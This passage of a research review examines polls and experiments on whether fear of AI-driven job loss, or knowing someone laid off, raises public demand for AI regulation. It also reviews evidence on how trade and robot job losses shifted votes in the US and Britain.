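In repeated polls, people have worried more about other people's jobs than about their own. In the December 2022 survey, 71% of workers expected a major impact from AI on workers generally, but only 40% expected one on themselves. Gallup's 2026 polls found the same pattern. In March 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people, and 79% were concerned that young people would find fewer jobs because of AI. However, the firm concluded that voters don't see job losses as an immediate threat.

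*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of leading with alarming answers and burying the finding that Americans are split almost evenly between optimism (44%) and pessimism (41%) about AI. The complaint has some force, because asking people how concerned they are encourages them to say they are. But the gap also appears in Pew and Gallup polls with quite different wording.

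Part of the gap arises because people can correctly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without expecting to lose their own. If AI were going to eliminate a tenth of all jobs and everyone knew it, every respondent would correctly expect fewer jobs, but only a tenth would correctly expect to lose theirs, a difference of 90 points.

To find out whether people underestimate their own risk, pollsters would have to ask about it on the same scale as the risk to others. They could ask workers what share of American workers will lose their jobs to AI within two years, and then what their own chance is. In a representative sample of workers, the two averages should match, because the individual risks add up to the expected number of jobs lost. Hartley and colleagues did ask about other people, but they asked for the chance that at least one coworker would lose a job to AI, which depends on how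 many coworkers someone has. A person with ten coworkers, each with an independent 20% risk, should answer 89%.

Ford's analysis compares heavy and light users of AI. Among workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy users also expected one on themselves, against 49% of light users. Among those who didn't expect a general impact, about 9% of both groups expected a personal one. Ford considers three reasons why people might think themselves safer than others. They may have no concrete picture of AI doing their job, they may focus on AI's failings to reassure themselves, or they may be optimistic by habit. Only the first reason predicts the finding that heavy users applied the general worry to themselves more often.

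I wouldn't lean on this very hard.

 

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Pew asked about "impact", which can be good or bad. Ford counts 35% of workers as heavy users, but so soon after ChatGPT's release, most of them must have meant AI in things like recommendations, maps and voice assistants. Heavy users may also have jobs that AI actually threatens more, and Ford could adjust only for broad industry. Still, the pattern matches the 2026 survey, in which people who used AI at work saw more risk to themselves.

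One would expect this gap if people learn about the country mainly from the news and about their own jobs mainly at work. Truck drivers and nurses may hear the same national forecast, but neither group can learn from it what will happen to their own jobs. People's fear for their own jobs varies with what they encounter at work. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in more exposed occupations put their risk at 21% and those in less exposed ones at 16%, and AI use and management matter too. None of these studies compared the sources directly, so this division between news and work is an inference.

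More than 70% of Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a friend's layoff can't persuade many more people of that. It has far more room to change how people see their own jobs, especially if the friend does similar work. A poll that asked only about expectations for the country could find almost no difference between people who know someone who lost a job to AI and people who don't, and so miss the effect on how they see their own jobs.

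## Whether a threat to jobs makes people want AI regulated

Researchers can't arrange for someone's friend to lose a job, so they have used substitutes to test whether feeling threatened makes people want regulation. They show a randomly chosen group something alarming about jobs, such as a forecast, a news story or an AI model doing their work, and then ask everyone the same questions about policy. Because the group is chosen at random, any clear difference in the answers should be an effect of what it was shown.

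In experiments, forecasts and news about other people's jobs have hardly changed what Americans want from the government. Watching ChatGPT do their own job affected workers' views more. Those who became more worried wanted more regulation, and those who became more hopeful wanted less. Most of these experiments took place before 2025, when models were weaker and the public was less pessimistic, so the small effects in particular may be out of date.

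### Forecasts and stories about other people's jobs

In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang, who ran the earlier experiments on automation, trade and immigration, surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether people react more strongly to a threat that is close in time. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, and each group was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's would be automated, and gave their views on policies including limits on automation, retraining and a universal basic income. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the study, which appeared in *The Journal of Politics*.

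Together, the forecasts modestly raised worry about technological unemployment. Individually, only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because people found that date easier to believe than an imminent one. Support for the policies stayed essentially the same.

If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question is nearly six points, so the study could have missed a rise of three or four points in support for limits on automation. People would probably also read the same text differently now. In March 2024 a forecast of mass replacement by 2026 was easy to dismiss, and Americans have become more pessimistic about AI and jobs since then.

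Reading a forecast of job losses is very different from knowing a friend who was laid off, because a forecast doesn't describe anyone who has lost a job. Ladreit came closer by describing layoffs at a particular company. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workers. In one version, the company was automating part of its production, and many of the employees would probably end up unemployed or in lower-paid jobs. The control version gave no reason for the layoffs.

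Respondents then rated six policies: retraining, financial help for people who lose their jobs, higher taxes on firms, regulation of how firms operate, tariffs, and limits on immigration. On average, learning that machines caused the layoffs didn't change their support for these policies. It did make them more worried about American jobs in general, though not about their own occupation, and more of them thought the company was justified in laying people off.

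The control group also read about layoffs, so this result concerns only the cause of a layoff, not whether the layoff itself affects people. Close to three-quarters of the control group supported retraining and financial help, but without a group that read about no layoffs, it is impossible to tell whether the story influenced them or they already held those views. For AI, the comparison suggests that hearing a friend say they were replaced by software may not create any more demand for government action than hearing only that they were laid off.

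Ladreit designed the experiment to detect effects of 0.13 standard deviations, or about 6.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The Danish effect on support for unemployment insurance was only about two points, which an experiment of this size would usually miss.

Information about automation can also reassure people. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed Americans and Germans, most of whom saw digital technology as a major threat to employment overall, while a quarter were worried about their own prospects. The study gave a random part of the sample scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market, and their concern fell. The effect depended on people's prior beliefs. Someone who expects AI to eliminate half of all jobs may be reassured by accurate information, even if it describes a serious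 problem.

### News about one's own kind of work

Heinrich and Witko (2025) asked directly about AI rules in one of the experiments that make the threat feel closer. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, they showed people news about how technology would affect either routine, repetitive work or white-collar, cognitive work, and compared them with a placebo group. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially when it concerned the reader's own type of job.

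On average, people responded only modestly to what Heinrich and Witko showed them, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly, and in the way the researchers had predicted. One possible reason is that people need some idea of what software can do before they see a news story as a warning about their own job. A claims handler who has never used a language model may read that AI threatens white-collar work and think of other people. If that is right, the same news would have more effect each year as more people learn what the models can do. But people who know about technology may also just follow this kind of news more closely, and so better understand what the researchers showed them.

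Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, made the threat more personal by giving people a figure for their own occupation. They surveyed 4,284 American workers, including some who were looking for work, before ChatGPT was released. On average, the workers estimated a 35% chance that they would lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI.

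The researchers then told about half of them the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey, in May 2020. For people who had guessed lower than that average, the number was bad news, and for those who had guessed higher it was good news. The size of the shock was therefore

shock = number shown − own estimate

A driver who guessed that the risk was 20% and then read a figure of 45% received a shock of +25 points, while a colleague who had guessed 70% received a shock of −25 points.

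The worse the news, the more redistribution people wanted. A number at least 50 points worse than expected raised workers' preferred average tax rate by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted. Bad news also made workers more likely to say they would join a union and less likely to say they would vote, but no more likely to retrain or change occupation. Good news had much weaker effects, except that it reduced support for government-funded retraining.

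Shocks of 50 points must have been rare. In Golin and Rauh's survey, the average risk for broad occupational groups ranged from under a quarter, in education and protective services, to nearly half, in food preparation and transport. Someone shown a figure of 50% would have had to estimate their own risk at zero to get a 50-point shock. A more ordinary shock of 20 or 25 points probably changed the preferred tax rate by no more than a point or two.

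The experiment also shows that simply comparing worried and unworried people can be misleading. In the control group, workers with no fear of displacement wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of displacement wanted a rate of about a third. Given that gap of at least 18 points across the whole scale, a difference of 50 to 100 points in fear goes with a difference of roughly 9 to 18 points in the preferred tax rate. The experiment produced a difference of 4 points. The effect may have been smaller because workers only half believed the number they saw, or fear and a preference for higher taxes may both come from something else, such as low income.

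Golin and Rauh told some workers that the number came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it was the opinion of people like them in similar jobs. The same number had slightly more effect on preferences for redistribution when workers thought it came from people like themselves. This is only limited evidence about word of mouth, because an average of strangers' opinions is very different from hearing from a friend. Still, it is the only result among these experiments that compares peers with experts as sources of the same threat.

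In Zhang's earlier studies, however, even information about people's own jobs changed their beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted, according to a review in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). The two sets of results may be compatible, because information that is good news for half the sample and bad news for the other half can leave the average unchanged.

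### Watching AI and using it

Seeing a machine do one's own job is the most direct threat short of a real layoff. *What if you see it?* (Gallego, 2026) presents an experiment by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Gallego and others with about 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the United States, in 98 occupations highly exposed to AI. The researchers showed the treated workers a video of ChatGPT doing their occupation's most frequent core task. The video made no argument, so viewers could take it as a threat or as good news about a useful tool.

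Workers whom the video made feel more threatened became more supportive of AI regulation, automation taxes, trade protection and codetermination, which gives employees a say in how companies are run. Those it made more optimistic became less supportive of all four. Support for traditional welfare policies changed much less. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that an earlier version of the experiment affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution.

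To separate the two kinds of worker, the researchers used a method called principal stratification. Every worker has two possible levels of worry, one after watching the video and one without it, and researchers can observe only one of them. They therefore have to infer how many workers the video alarms, how many it reassures and how many it leaves unmoved, and then estimate its effect on policy views within each type. If s is the share of workers of a given type and e is the effect on them, the average effect is

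s(alarmed) × e(alarmed) + s(reassured) × e(reassured) + s(unmoved) × e(unmoved)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the video alarms 30% of workers, raising their support for regulation by ten points, and reassures 25%, lowering theirs by ten. If the other workers' views don't change, average support rises by only half a point. Comparing averages would show almost no effect, even though the video changed the views of more than half the workers.

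This is the strongest evidence so far that a threat to people's own jobs makes them want AI regulated. But the researchers can't observe which type each worker belongs to, so the estimates for each type depend on assumptions as well as random assignment. The experiment also covers only workers in exposed occupations, so it can't show how the same video would affect other people, such as roofers or pensioners.

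How many workers feel threatened probably depends on how good the model is. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with recent models, though they didn't ask about policy. Participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and other participants said how much they would pay to play them. The researchers also had an AI design games on its own. Before seeing the AI's games, amateur designers expected them to sell for 9 cents less than their own, while professionals from creative industries, such as graphic designers and game developers, expected 17 cents less.

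Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they played its game. They were right, because in the main study buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs', and the professionals' games also sold for less than the AI's. If workers in other fields are as overconfident, a demonstration like Gallego's would alarm more people with today's models than it did with the ChatGPT of a year or two ago. However, losing to an AI at game design in an online study isn't the same as fearing for one's job.

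Using AI can have the opposite effect. Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment from July 19 to 28, 2023, with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

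The people who used it were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They were more likely to think AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to support government limits on it. Yet they also favoured more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. The published article, also called *Rage against the machine?* (2025), describes the policy effect more narrowly, as stronger support for "activating" policies that help people back into work, such as retraining.

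Haslberger and colleagues think the motive was sociotropic, meaning that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to gain from it but worried about workers who would lose out. If so, the same person would want less regulation of AI but more help for those it harms, although support for regulation and support for such help usually go together. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Before the experiment, they had registered predictions that users would become more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, and both were wrong.

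The surveys in which heavy users of AI were more afraid for their jobs left open whether using AI causes that fear. In the experiment, using ChatGPT for half an hour did not by itself make people afraid. But the tasks were reading and writing, which weren't the core of most participants' jobs and were also what the less fearful users in those surveys mostly did with AI. The participants also had ChatGPT accounts in July 2023, so they were early adopters with some reason to feel ahead of everyone else.

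In another experiment, which began in February 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They told some workers that an algorithm had hired them and chosen their task, and others that a person had. Some got the task that most people would prefer, rating the tone of comments for $3, and others got a duller one that paid $1. Several days later, in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer, the workers said whether they supported using algorithms in place of officials to make government decisions.

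Working for an algorithm affected how well people worked and how much time they spent on the task, but not their support for AI in government. The comments they read while working did affect that support. Some workers read experts' predictions about AI, either hopeful or gloomy. These changed their attitudes even when the predictions contradicted their earlier views, and the change lasted at least several days.

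An algorithm that hands out a $1 task is not much of a threat, and the question was about government use of AI, not rules to protect jobs. But the result fits an older idea in political science that people often keep their own experiences separate from their politics until news coverage or politicians connect the two. People could likewise see a friend's layoff as a personal misfortune and not connect it to politics.

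### Why the results differ

The table lists the experiments roughly in order of how close the threat came to the respondent.

| Experiment | Sample and date | Threat | Effect on demand for government action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menon and Zhang, as described by UC Merced | 2,440 US adults, March 2024 | Forecast that AI will replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Essentially none |
| Ladreit | 2,977 US adults, August–September 2022 | Layoffs blamed on machines, compared with unexplained layoffs | None on average |
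| Heinrich and Witko | Published in 2025 | News about routine or white-collar work | Modest on average, strong among people who know technology |
| Golin and Rauh | 4,284 US workers, before ChatGPT | Risk estimate for the respondent's own occupation | Preferred tax rate up 4 points after very bad news |
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 UK adults with ChatGPT accounts, July 2023 | Using ChatGPT for office tasks | Less support for limits on AI, more for social policy |
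| Algorithm as boss | Over 1,500 US online workers, from February 2023 | Hired and assigned work by an algorithm | None on support for AI in government |
| Gallego | About 6,000 workers in Germany, Italy and the US, presented in 2026 | Video of ChatGPT doing the respondent's main task | More support for AI regulation among the threatened, less among the optimistic |

Whether people thought the threat applied to them explains much of the difference. Ladreit's readers worried about American jobs in general but not about their own occupation, and their policy views did not change. Gallego's threatened workers, whose views did change, had just watched ChatGPT do their own work. The Danish finding about similar work fits this pattern.

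Direct experience with AI doesn't necessarily make people want more regulation. Haslberger's participants used ChatGPT themselves, found it helpful, and wanted fewer limits on it. A friend's job loss to AI is unlikely to make it seem helpful, which is one reason to expect knowing someone displaced by AI to have a more consistent effect than using the technology.

People may also demand less regulation if they don't think job losses to automation are unfair. Ladreit's respondents didn't see automation as especially unfair to workers. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, buyers paid no more for a game when they learned that a person had designed it, even in the study where they had just designed games for the same market and so had reason to sympathise with other designers. AI layoffs could still seem less fair than a new machine in a food factory, for instance when a profitable company dismisses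 experienced staff, but none of these experiments varied such circumstances.

People's existing beliefs determine whether a given piece of information is good or bad news to them, as Arntz and colleagues and Golin and Rauh both found. Existing beliefs also limit how much demand for regulation can rise. Since 68% of Americans already say that the government has done too little to regulate AI, a five-point increase would require about one in six of the rest to change their minds, and some of them have presumably thought about it and disagree. A threat to jobs could still make people care more about an opinion they already hold, but a question with three possible answers wouldn't measure that.

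A few minutes of reading is also a weak substitute for seeing a friend lose a job. The median respondent spent 7.1 minutes on Ladreit's whole survey, while someone whose friend loses a job may hear about it for months. But most researchers ask their questions straight after the treatment, when its effect is largest. Battiston and colleagues went back to some of their respondents about two months later and found that the effects of reading a political statement about AI had disappeared. These experiments could easily understate the effect of personal contact and overstate the effect of a single news story.

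The studies also measured different outcomes. Several of the weak results concern welfare or general business regulation, whereas Gallego's effects were mainly on policies aimed at the technology itself. In an earlier experiment by Gallego and others, cited by Haslberger and colleagues, information about technological risk likewise raised support for slowing technology down but not for compensating workers. A null result for basic income is therefore weak evidence about AI regulation. Menon and Zhang's result is stronger evidence, because they asked about limits on automation and still found almost no change.

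People's reactions may also depend on what their job means to them beyond the pay. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) analysed a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, one of Jacobs's employers, supported the survey. Only about a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The rest valued it mainly for its purpose, the company of other people or the status it gave them. Among those workers, expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry was more strongly associated with pessimism about politics, and they were more inclined to think that the political system was "rigged". This is a correlation, and gloomy people may expect the worst of both AI and politics. If it reflects a reaction to AI, offering displaced workers money may reduce demand for regulation less than economists would expect.

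### The missing test

None of these experiments involved a friend, a relative or a former colleague. A search found no study that measures whether knowing someone displaced by AI makes people want AI regulated. Some studies come close, but they examine people's own exposure or what they have read, not whom they know. In *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, Grant, Green and Evans use surveys from Britain and the United States to compare how much people's exposure to AI at work and their concern for the country shape demand for regulation. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, presented at a conference in April 2026, tests whether correcting people's beliefs about their own job's automation risk changes the policies they support. Two registered experiments, *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* (on online workers and freelancers) and *Perceptions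 on AI in the Italian labor market*, give people different information about AI and then ask about policy.

The Annenberg survey already covers regulation and worry over jobs, so a first step would be to add one question on whether the respondent knows someone who lost a job to AI. The answers would be hard to interpret, though. People who know a displaced worker are younger and more likely to work in technology, and people who already distrust AI are quicker to blame it for a friend's layoff. In that case, demand for regulation would cause the reported contact rather than result from it.

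Following the same people over time would deal with part of this. Every few months, researchers would ask a panel who they know that has lost a job, without mentioning AI, and only then ask what they think the reason was. They would then compare changes in support for regulation between people who had newly heard of an AI layoff, people who had heard of some other layoff, and people who had heard of none. If 5% of respondents came to know someone displaced by AI within a year, and support for regulation was 68%, a simple comparison would need about 14,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Hartley and colleagues surveyed more people than that in six waves, so the size is feasible, although keeping the same people in a panel is harder than recruiting new ones.

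A randomised test is also possible, because laid-off workers don't tell everyone they know at once. Researchers would recruit people who had recently lost their jobs to AI, as confirmed by both the worker and the employer. Each worker would list acquaintances who hadn't yet heard, and would agree to write them a short message about what happened, in the worker's own words. A coin toss for each acquaintance would decide whether the message went out now or two months later. Everyone on the list would answer a general opinion survey that seemed unrelated to the worker, before the first messages went out and again a few weeks later.

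Nobody would be deceived about the layoff, and everyone would eventually hear about it. Comparing acquaintances of the same worker would also remove the differences between, say, a software developer's friends and a warehouse worker's. Detecting a five-point effect would take about 1,400 people in each group, or about 700 if people's answers before and after have a correlation of around 0.7. With 700 people in each group and five participants from each worker's list, the researchers would need to recruit 280 laid-off workers. Detecting a two-point effect, like the one in Denmark, would take about six times as many people.

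The survey should ask about the risk to the respondent's own job, the outlook for the country's jobs, and regulation. Because most people already say they want more regulation, it should also ask which of several problems the government should deal with first. Comparing respondents whose acquaintance did similar work to theirs with everyone else would help show whether people are motivated by concern for themselves (egotropic) or for the country (sociotropic). If people became more worried about their own jobs but no more supportive of regulation, that would suggest the worry doesn't lead to demand for regulation.

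Researchers should run the same test with workers whose employers closed an office or lost a contract. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether acquaintances were reacting to AI or to the job loss itself. The design can't measure the effect on a worker's partner, parents and closest friends, because they will nearly always have heard the news already. The effect is probably largest for them, and only the panel could measure it.

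## How trade, robots and AI have changed votes

Import competition and industrial robots have put people out of work in hundreds of places, and researchers have compared how those places voted afterwards with how others did. Where more jobs disappeared, voters tended to turn against the president in office, or towards parties and causes that promised to protect workers from foreign competition, usually by only about one or two percentage points. These studies didn't ask voters whether they knew someone who had lost a job, so they can't separate any effect of personal contact from the other effects of a factory closing.

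The evidence on AI is newer and contradictory. Depending on the study, people or places more exposed to AI lean towards the Democrats, the radical right or the mainstream right. The studies disagree partly because they measure what AI could do, or how many firms are hiring people to work with it, rather than how many people have lost work to it.

### How researchers measure a place's exposure

Comparing places with many layoffs to places with few would be misleading. A county may lose jobs because its employers are badly run or its young people are leaving, and either could also change how it votes. Researchers therefore look at what each place produced before the shock and calculate how hard a national change should have hit it. Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, do this for Chinese imports and British regions. In words, their formula is

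exposure of a region = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs) × (national rise in the industry's imports ÷ national number of workers in the industry)

Suppose two towns each have 30% of their workers in factories. In the first, 20% of all workers make textiles and 10% make food. In the second, 5% make textiles and 25% make food. If imports from China rise by €4,000 for every textile worker in the country and by €200 for every food worker, the first town's exposure is 0.20 × 4,000 + 0.10 × 200 = €820 per worker. The second town's is 0.05 × 4,000 + 0.25 × 200 = €250. The first town is more than three times as exposed, although factories employ the same share of workers in both.

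In Britain between 1990 and 2007, the average region's exposure to imports rose by €320 per worker over a typical five-year period. Regional increases ranged from €60 in Camden and the City of London to €750 in Leicester. Economists call this method a shift-share design because it combines a national shift with local shares. Studies of robots use the number of robots each industry installed instead of the rise in imports.

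Imports can also rise for reasons other than foreign competition. If Americans buy more furniture, imports and American furniture jobs both grow, and imports look less harmful than they are. Governments may also protect industries in places they care about, and people there may vote differently regardless of imports. Researchers therefore use an instrument, a variable that affects local votes only through its effect on imports.

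*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan, as the instrument for its sales to the United States. Colantone and Stanig use China's sales to the United States as the instrument for its sales to Britain. If sales of Chinese textiles rise in many countries at once, the reason is probably that Chinese factories have improved, rather than that American demand has changed. The researchers first predict each place's exposure from the foreign figures, then relate votes only to the predicted part. Robot studies do the same with robots installed abroad. The method can still go wrong if demand rises in all rich countries together, as it might when a new gadget becomes popular.

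The design compares places with each other, so it misses whatever affects them all equally. If television reports about closed factories turned exposed and unexposed towns equally against trade, the estimate would leave that out. The design also gives everyone in a town the same exposure score, so a laid-off machinist and a dentist are treated as equally exposed.

### Import competition

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025) attributes the loss of 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs over seven years, a little over 1% of all American jobs, to China's growing competitiveness. If AI had caused all of the shortfall among young workers in the payroll data described earlier, the loss would be about as large. But the manufacturing losses were heavily concentrated in places that made the goods China began to sell, so they greatly affected some towns while most of the country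 barely noticed them.

Autor and colleagues compared places at the 75th percentile of exposure with places at the 25th. They used the presidential elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016 because a two-term president was stepping down each time, and voters often favour a sitting president. The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the more exposed place. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published estimates.

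| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000 to 2008 | +0.9 points | 0.0 to +1.9 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000 to 2016 | +1.0 points | 0.0 to +2.0 |
| Turnout in House elections, 2002 to 2010 | +2.6 points | +0.7 to +4.4 |
| Republican share of the House vote, 2002 to 2010 | −0.5 points | −6.3 to +5.2 |
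| Chance of electing a Republican to the House, 2002 to 2010 | +11.8 points | +0.2 to +23.4 |

The effect of imports on presidential votes is small and only just distinguishable from zero. The change in the Republican share between 2000 and 2016 had a standard deviation of about ten points across counties, so imports explain little of the variation. Adjusting for industry, region, demographics and earlier votes also cuts the estimate for 2000 to 2016 by more than half. Autor and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence, which suggests that counties more exposed to freer trade with China turned away from Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008.

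The effect on House seats looks much larger because a few votes can decide a close district. Republicans seem to have gained votes in competitive districts and lost some in their safe districts, but both estimates are imprecise.

Exposure to imports also helped conservative Republicans in mostly white areas and liberal Democrats in areas where white people were a minority. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data by racial makeup increases the risk of a chance finding, but *Gone for Good* (Baccini and Weymouth, 2021) reports a similar pattern in three presidential elections. Where manufacturing layoffs were high, white voters were more likely to back Republican challengers, while Black voters were more likely to back Democrats. Baccini and Weymouth argue that some white voters experience factory closures as a threat to their group's standing.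 If they are right, people who hear about the same layoff can move in opposite political directions, so the average political change in a town may be close to zero even though many of its residents reacted.

Feigenbaum and Hall, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that import competition made members of Congress more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts and about twice as large in competitive ones. Job losses may therefore change what politicians in both parties support while barely changing which party wins, so election results alone would not be enough to detect this kind of public demand.

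Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union is easier to interpret than an American election because every voter faced the same question. Colantone and Stanig compared 167 regions with others in the same part of the country. Leave's vote share was about two points higher in regions with €140 more exposure per worker, or one standard deviation. In Wales, their estimate implies that Leave's share would be 4.5 points higher in the Gwent Valleys, among the most exposed tenth of regions, than in Cardiff and the Vale of Glamorgan, among the least exposed tenth. The actual difference was 16 points. Leave won with 51.9%, so an effect of this size could have mattered greatly to the result, but most of the variation between regions had other causes.

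### When voters have someone to blame

Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, came closer to counting the workers who lost jobs to trade. The US government offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, but someone must apply on behalf of the workers at each plant. Between 1996 and 2004, 22,287 applications covered about 2.1 million workers, according to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a press release about the research. Margalit matched these applications to layoffs and votes in 3,111 counties.

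Voters punished the sitting president substantially more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, particularly to offshoring, than for jobs lost for other reasons. In the press release, Margalit suggests that offshoring comes with "a recognized 'villain' in the form of a foreign country". Similarly, in Mutz's experiments, the stated cause of a job loss changed the policies people wanted.

Trade-related layoffs lowered George W. Bush's national vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2004, as much as a half-point rise in county unemployment would have, according to a passage from Margalit's article quoted on the political science website Good Authority. Margalit thinks the benefits of trade to the wider economy probably made up for this loss. But in the hardest-hit counties the loss was more than four points, and in Wisconsin it was larger than the swing needed to change the state's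 result.

Voters also punished Bush less where the government approved more of the affected workers for help. The simplest explanation is that the help made people less angry or gave the workers something better to tell their friends. But officials don't approve applications at random, and places where unions or employers are good at filling in the forms may also have recovered faster. That alone could have softened the reaction.

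When AI causes a layoff, the obvious one to blame is the company that sold the software or the employer who bought it. It is less clear whether voters would also blame the president. Trade agreements are government policy, so a worker whose plant moves to Mexico can reasonably hold politicians responsible. To blame politicians for an AI layoff, voters would have to believe that the government could have stopped it and chose not to. The two-thirds of Americans who say the government has done too little to regulate AI may already believe part of this.

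### Robots

Robots also seem to have moved votes towards the right. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared the change in the Republican vote share between 2012 and 2016 with local growth in robot use before each election. Donald Trump gained more in labour markets where robots had spread further. The pattern held among counties in the same state, and after adjusting for offshoring, trade and the share of routine jobs. Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had stopped growing in the years before the 2016 election.

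Autor and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the same three states for a scenario in which the China shock was half as large. Both calculations can be right because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so any influence that moved half a point of the vote could have decided the election. Neither calculation implies a large effect.

Frey and colleagues also ask why people accept some new machines and resist others. From 1780 to 1840, the classic period of the Industrial Revolution, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while real wages rose by 14%. Workers rioted in Lancashire in 1779, and the Luddites smashed machines between 1811 and 1813. In 20th-century America, railway telegraphers and telephone operators lost their jobs to machines with much less resistance, because most people could move into better-paid work. On this account, the political reaction to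 AI depends on what laid-off workers find next as well as on how many there are. The American survey evidence described earlier is consistent with this, since finding a job after unemployment made people more optimistic about the country.

A regional measure of exposure to robots misses differences between workers, because the same factory can employ a welder whom a robot replaces and an engineer who maintains the robot. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated exposure for each person. They combined the occupations the person would probably have had in the labour market as it was before automation, how easily machines can do each occupation, and how fast robots were spreading in that country and year. Using the person's current occupation instead would make a welder who lost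 his job to a robot and now drives a taxi look safe from robots.

Anelli and colleagues found that people who were more exposed to robots gave more support to the radical right in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Colantone, a co-author, told Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked on the study, that people who lose from trade and people who lose from automation tend to vote in similar ways. He also sees a reason for optimism, because imports ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots are usually successful and so in principle produce money that governments could spend on the people who lose out.

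Radical-right parties campaign mainly on immigration rather than automation, so a vote for one is weak evidence that the voter wants robots restricted. It is better evidence of the response Wu found among American workers, many of whom reacted to the threat of automation by wanting fewer immigrants and less trade.

### The laid-off worker or everyone around them

A regional effect could come from the people who lost their jobs, from their friends and neighbours, or from both. The best evidence for a reaction beyond those workers comes from Colantone and Stanig's Brexit study, which supplemented the referendum results with a survey of more than 31,000 people in the weeks before the vote. People in regions that had faced more Chinese imports were more likely to favour Leave, and the effect was no weaker among service workers, whose jobs Chinese factories can't take directly. Colantone and Stanig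 conclude that voters' reaction was sociotropic, meaning they responded to what was happening around them and not only to their own situation.

But service workers can lose income too, since a hairdresser has fewer customers after the local factory closes. Retired people are a better test because their income mostly doesn't depend on the local economy, and they were the one group whose votes the import shock didn't seem to affect. If voters were reacting out of concern for their community, pensioners should have reacted too, because they live in the same places and often have children and former colleagues who lost work. Their apparent lack of reaction suggests that self-interest mattered more than Colantone and Stanig allow. However, older people were more likely to vote Leave everywhere, which may have left less room for local conditions to increase their support.

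Americans over 65 are among the strongest supporters of AI regulation. If the British pattern holds, their support probably has little to do with local layoffs.

By a rough calculation from Margalit's figures, laid-off workers alone could account for all the votes Bush lost because of trade. He lost one vote for every 7.1 jobs lost to trade. About half of voters already opposed him, so the press release suggests that the real rate was one vote for every 3.5 jobs lost by people whose votes he could still lose. If seven people lost their jobs and three or four of them had supported Bush, only one of those supporters had to change their vote, even if none of their friends or relatives changed theirs.

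Two other findings cast some doubt on that explanation. In the older American studies that Mutz reviewed, losing a job had almost no effect on how people voted, so the missing votes may have come from other people. By the same arithmetic as before, the Danish data also imply that each newly unemployed person created about 0.8 left-wing voters through friends of friends alone, far more than Margalit's 0.14 votes per lost job (one vote per 7.1 jobs).

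The two numbers measure different things, votes for the left and votes against a president, but part of the gap between them may come from the method. A comparison of counties detects only reactions inside the county where the jobs disappeared. If a laid-off worker's sister lives two counties away and changes her vote, her county shifts slightly against the president, and the estimated effect of the layoffs shrinks. Mastrosavvas, at Cardiff University, found signs of this in Britain, where support for Leave across 143 regions probably responded to import competition in other local labour markets as well as in the voter's own. News passing between relatives and former colleagues would produce that pattern, but so would commuting, or firms in one town losing customers in another.

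Anelli and colleagues measured each person's exposure and still found that the more vulnerable people were the ones who moved to the radical right. The community may matter, but its members don't all react alike.

### Whether culture explains the votes better

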